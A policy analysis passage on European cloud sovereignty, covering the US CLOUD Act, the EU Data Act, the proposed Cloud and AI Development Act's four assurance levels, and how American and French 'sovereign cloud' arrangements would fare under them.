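Under the US CLOUD Act, investigators still need a legal order to get data from foreign data centres, normally a judge's warrant if they want the contents of files. The Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt what they store. A provider can ask a court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law, but the Act's own procedure for this applies only to countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, such as Britain. The EU began negotiating one in 2019.

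The CLOUD Act covers only the disclosure of data. An American order to stop serving a customer would rest on other laws, such as the sanctions in the International Criminal Court case or the export controls of June 2026. A European company could keep its data beyond the reach of the CLOUD Act and still depend on software that an American supplier might have to withdraw.

### Microsoft's testimony in the French Senate

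On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that it had never happened. He said Microsoft rejects unfounded requests and tries to refer investigators to the customer, but has to comply with a valid order.

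AWS similarly says that since 2020 it has not given the American government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States. It began publishing the number of such disclosures that year.

These statements suggest that such disclosures are rare, but outsiders can't verify them. American courts can forbid a provider to tell the customer about an order, and companies may publish the number of national security orders they receive only in broad ranges. An employee in France might also be unaware of a secret order served on the head office. A government choosing a cloud for the next ten years has to consider how American policy might change, which it can't predict from past figures.

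### What the Data Act already requires

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, already requires cloud providers to take technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU if that access would break EU or member-state law. Other rules, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protect personal data. Model weights are probably non-personal data in most cases, so the Data Act should cover a developer's checkpoints.

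A provider may obey a foreign order that rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. Without an agreement, the order must be specific and give reasons, and the provider must be able to object before a court that can take EU law into account. The provider must then disclose as little data as possible and tell the customer first, unless this would harm a criminal investigation. If an American warrant didn't meet these conditions, the provider would have to break either American or EU law.

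The Data Act also makes it easier to change providers. Providers can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The old provider then normally has 30 days to help with the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible, and must keep the service running in the meantime. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, providers can no longer charge for switching, including for moving the data out.

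These rights are most useful to a customer that leaves by choice while its account still works. They wouldn't have stopped Google from suspending Railway, and they don't help a developer find 10,000 GPUs elsewhere. The Commission considers the Data Act useful but insufficient, because it makes leaving an American cloud easier without creating European alternatives.

### The four levels

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets out the plan, and its *Annex to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) gives the detailed criteria. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes the proposal as an attempt to extend ideas that member states have already tried, notably SecNumCloud, France's security label for cloud services. SecNumCloud caps non-European ownership of a provider at 24% for any single shareholder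 and 39% in total.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed | Allowed with safeguards | Only from countries the Commission approves, with safeguards | Forbidden |
| Staff | Outside contractors may give support from abroad | In the EU; EU citizens if the customer requires it | In the EU and EU citizens | In the EU and EU citizens |
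| Foreign software | No specific rule | Allowed, with a plan for replacing it | Allowed, with a plan for replacing it | No foreign control over its development |
| Who checks | The provider | An independent auditor | An independent auditor | An independent auditor |

A national authority would also review the evidence before recognising a service, except that small and medium-sized companies would qualify for level 1 automatically on their own declaration. All four levels would require the provider to be legally established in the EU. At the first three, customers' data would have to stay there unless the public body explicitly asks otherwise.

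At level 2, a foreign-controlled provider would have to show that its owners can't restrict the service and that no foreign government or company can read customers' data or disrupt the service. It would also have to show that its owners can't make it apply foreign sanctions, unless those sanctions are legitimate under EU or national law. This last requirement fits the case of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor almost exactly.

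Providers at levels 2 and 3 that use foreign software would have to block any remote feature that could disrupt it and let auditors inspect its security-critical source code. They would also need a plan for switching software if the supplier failed or its government imposed restrictions. If a hosted AI model counts as a software component, a provider selling Claude Fable 5 at these levels would have needed a replacement ready before the order of June 2026.

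No level requires customers to hold their own encryption keys. From level 2 upwards, the annex requires the provider's cryptographic material to be in the EU. Auditors of a foreign-controlled provider should also look for evidence that it cannot comply with a foreign request for customers' data, "including encrypted data". An American provider therefore couldn't qualify merely by offering external keys.

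### Who would have to use them

Level 1 would be the minimum for public bodies and EU institutions. Each member state would also have to identify the public activities that help preserve "public order", in fields such as defence, policing, justice, health and energy, and decide whether each needs level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission could overrule a choice it considered inadequate. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* reports that about a fifth of public-sector work is expected to need level 2.

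Public bodies could buy an unrecognised service only if no reasonable alternative exists, a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or compliance would be disproportionately expensive.

Private companies, including AI developers, would not have to use any of the levels. The Commission could later require companies in highly critical sectors to assess and address their risks. The Commission also expects regulated industries to copy public buyers, which might encourage providers to offer the same protection to private customers.

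The law would apply one year after it entered into force, and the first risk assessments would be due by then. Public bodies would then have at most 12 months to make any move these assessments required. If the law entered into force at the end of 2027, for example, the last of these moves might not finish until the end of 2029.

The proposal still has to pass the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, so its criteria may change. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing last updated on 18 November, listed the proposal as legislation in progress. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that lawmakers were pushing to reduce dependence on foreign providers. Eurosmart (2026), a digital security industry group, wants to close level 3 to all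 foreign-controlled providers and remove the exceptions that let data leave the EU at levels 2 and 3.

### Whether American providers could qualify

An American company's European subsidiary could qualify for level 1 if it kept its equipment and data in the EU and met the security rules. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) was therefore wrong to describe the four levels as "standards no US provider can legally meet". Level 1 excludes providers from countries that make companies report software flaws to the government before anyone is known to have exploited them. This exclusion seems aimed at China, which has required such reports since 2021.

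Level 2 is formally open to American providers, but they might struggle to prove that they meet it. The CLOUD Act applies to any data a parent company controls, so a European subsidiary would need enough legal and technical independence to refuse its parent's demands. According to Mondaq, an American provider might have to separate its European operations significantly. Much would depend on how strictly auditors and national authorities interpreted the word "prevented".

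For level 3, the Commission would first have to approve the United States as a country. Among other conditions, the country must have:

- a decision under the GDPR that it protects personal data adequately
- no means of compelling a provider to disrupt its service or apply sanctions that EU or national law doesn't accept
- no measures that impede the provider from supplying state-of-the-art technology
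- a market open to European cloud services

The United States has a data protection decision, but it covers only companies that join a certification scheme. The other conditions are harder to meet, because American sanctions can require companies to stop serving foreigners, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department kept two of the newest AI models from foreign users. If the Commission assessed the United States honestly, it could hardly approve it unless American law changed. The Commission could still be lenient for diplomatic reasons, which may be why Eurosmart wants to remove the exception.

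American technology could also reach level 3 through joint ventures. According to a note in the annex, joint ventures between European and foreign companies "can qualify for this level". It is unclear which level this refers to, but the note follows a rule for level 3. A European-controlled company could therefore probably run Google's or Microsoft's software at that level.

Level 4 excludes American providers and apparently most American software too, because no foreign company may have effective control over how the software develops, including which security flaws are fixed first. The rules don't cover hardware, so a level 4 cloud could contain NVIDIA GPUs, but these depend on drivers and the CUDA library, which NVIDIA controls. Read literally, level 4 would therefore rule out the chips that most AI developers use.

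Tech Times is therefore right about level 4 and, in practice, about American companies acting alone at level 3. But most public services would need only level 1.

### Who could switch off a sovereign cloud

American companies already sell "sovereign" services in Europe. The Commission thinks these tailored versions don't solve the core problems, which are the reach of foreign law and the risk of disruption. This is a fair criticism of some, such as Microsoft's Data Guardian, which adds European oversight of Microsoft's engineers but leaves the company in charge of the service. Under other services, a different operator runs the machines.

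| Arrangement | Who employs the operators | Who supplies updates | Who could switch it off | If American support ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Azure, with Microsoft's promise to go to court | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | European partners would try to take over |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon's European subsidiaries | Amazon | Amazon, through its ownership | Designed to keep running in isolation |
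| S3NS | S3NS, which Thales controls | Google | S3NS | Would keep running, but without Google's fixes |
| Bleu | Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini own | Microsoft | Bleu | Would keep running, but without Microsoft's fixes |
| Disconnected Azure software | The customer or its contractor | Microsoft, with the customer installing them | The customer | Would keep running, subject to the licence |

In April 2025, Microsoft promised to contest suspension orders in court. It offered to write the promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission, so a private AI developer can't assume that its own contract includes it. The promise gives Microsoft a reason to resist an order, but Microsoft would have to obey while the case continued unless a judge paused the order. Anthropic had a few hours to comply with an order in June 2026, so there may be little time to get a pause.

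Microsoft also planned for losing in court. It said it would keep a backup of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use it. The partners would still need access to the data centres, as well as people who understood the code. Taking over such a large system in an emergency would be extremely difficult, and service might well stop in the meantime.

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It has its own login and billing systems, so a failure in AWS's main cloud shouldn't stop it. European subsidiaries run it with staff who live in the EU, and AWS says these staff have access to a copy of the source code. It should therefore keep running through a broken transatlantic cable or a long loss of contact with the United States.

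A legal order would be harder to withstand because Amazon owns the subsidiaries. If the US government ordered Amazon to close the service, the local directors might refuse, arguing that German law forbade them to comply. But Amazon could try to replace them, and nobody knows how a court would rule. If the staff did keep the cloud running, they would have to write their own security fixes. Under the proposed law, Amazon's ownership would limit this cloud to level 2.

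**S3NS and Bleu** are French companies that run American cloud software in their own data centres with their own staff. S3NS uses Google's software and received the SecNumCloud label in December 2025. Bleu uses Microsoft's. Neither Google nor Microsoft should be able to log in and stop the service, so the main risk is that the US government forbids them to supply updates.

Without updates, the machines would keep running but become less secure. Microsoft normally publishes security fixes every month, and attackers study those fixes to find the flaws being repaired. Within about a month, Bleu could be running software with publicly known flaws. Its engineers could block some attacks by other means, so its security might remain acceptable for months, but probably not for years. Both companies could plausibly reach level 3, but not level 4 while Google and Microsoft control the software.

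**Disconnected Azure software.** Microsoft also sells a version of Azure that runs on customers' own servers without any connection to Microsoft, so Microsoft can't remotely suspend an account or copy a file. Customers have to install updates themselves, and should check whether the licence needs renewing and what happens if Microsoft can't renew it. This arrangement gives customers the most independence of the five, but they have to buy and maintain all the hardware, so it suits running a finished model better than training a large one.

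All five depend on foreign chips. A restart fixes many hardware failures, but a large training cluster would steadily shrink if export controls cut off spare parts.

Foreign authorities can also demand data from European-owned providers. In 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order requiring OVHcloud, a French provider with a Canadian subsidiary, to give police in Canada data stored in France and elsewhere. Under the Commission's proposal, a provider at level 2 or above would have to separate itself from its foreign subsidiaries so that they had no access to European customers' data and no authority to demand it.

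### Objections to the proposal

Trade groups for American companies call the proposal protectionist. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) sets out the objections of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google. The Commission answers that the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement allows exceptions to protect public order. This helps explain why levels 2 to 4 apply only to activities that affect public order.

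Critics on the other side think this makes the law too weak. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026), written for the think tank Open Future, argued that the law was more likely to preserve the status quo than to help European providers grow. If a fifth of public work needs level 2 and much less needs levels 3 and 4, American companies could keep most of their public customers in Europe. The Commission could reply that some public data, such as a hospital's canteen menu, doesn't need the same protection as patient records.

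The Commission accepts that public authorities and providers will face extra costs, but expects cheaper IT systems and faster purchasing to offset them. It paid for much of the evidence, hiring a consortium led by the consultancy Technopolis to support its impact assessment. The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board approved the assessment in May 2026 but asked for further improvements. Estimates from trade groups need at least as much caution as the Commission's evidence, because the companies that fund these groups could lose sales.

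Some of the published figures cover only administration. A joint purchasing service, for example, would cost about €6 million a year, which a 2% fee on €300 million of spending would cover. Moving existing systems to new providers could cost far more, and that cost depends on how many activities governments assign to the higher levels.

**Security.** A smaller provider may have fewer people to detect attacks, and several of the GPU clouds that SemiAnalysis tested had serious flaws. Requiring staff to be EU citizens also reduces the number of specialists a provider can hire. S3NS checks Google's updates before installing them, which protects against a malicious update but can delay the fix for a known flaw.

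The proposal reduces this risk by requiring a security certificate from level 2 upwards. But the EU hasn't yet adopted its cloud certification scheme, so national schemes would have to serve for now. Providers would also choose and pay their auditors, as Microsoft did with Kratos. Auditors couldn't charge fees that depend on the result, or sell the provider other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit.

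In April 2026 the Commission awarded four providers a €180 million contract for sovereign cloud services, using two different scores. The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system* reported that the Commission had to publish a clarification after questions about its method. A combined score can hide a serious weakness if other marks are good enough to offset it. The proposed law would instead require a service to meet every criterion for its level.

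Europe may not have enough AI computing power to offer at the higher levels. European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign companies hold over 70%. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by limiting permit procedures in special zones to 12 months.

Until then, a public body that wanted to train a large model might find no recognised service with enough GPUs. It could then use the exception for missing alternatives to rent from an American cloud without meeting any level. Governments would probably need this exception most often for large AI projects, so some of their most valuable models could end up with the least protection.
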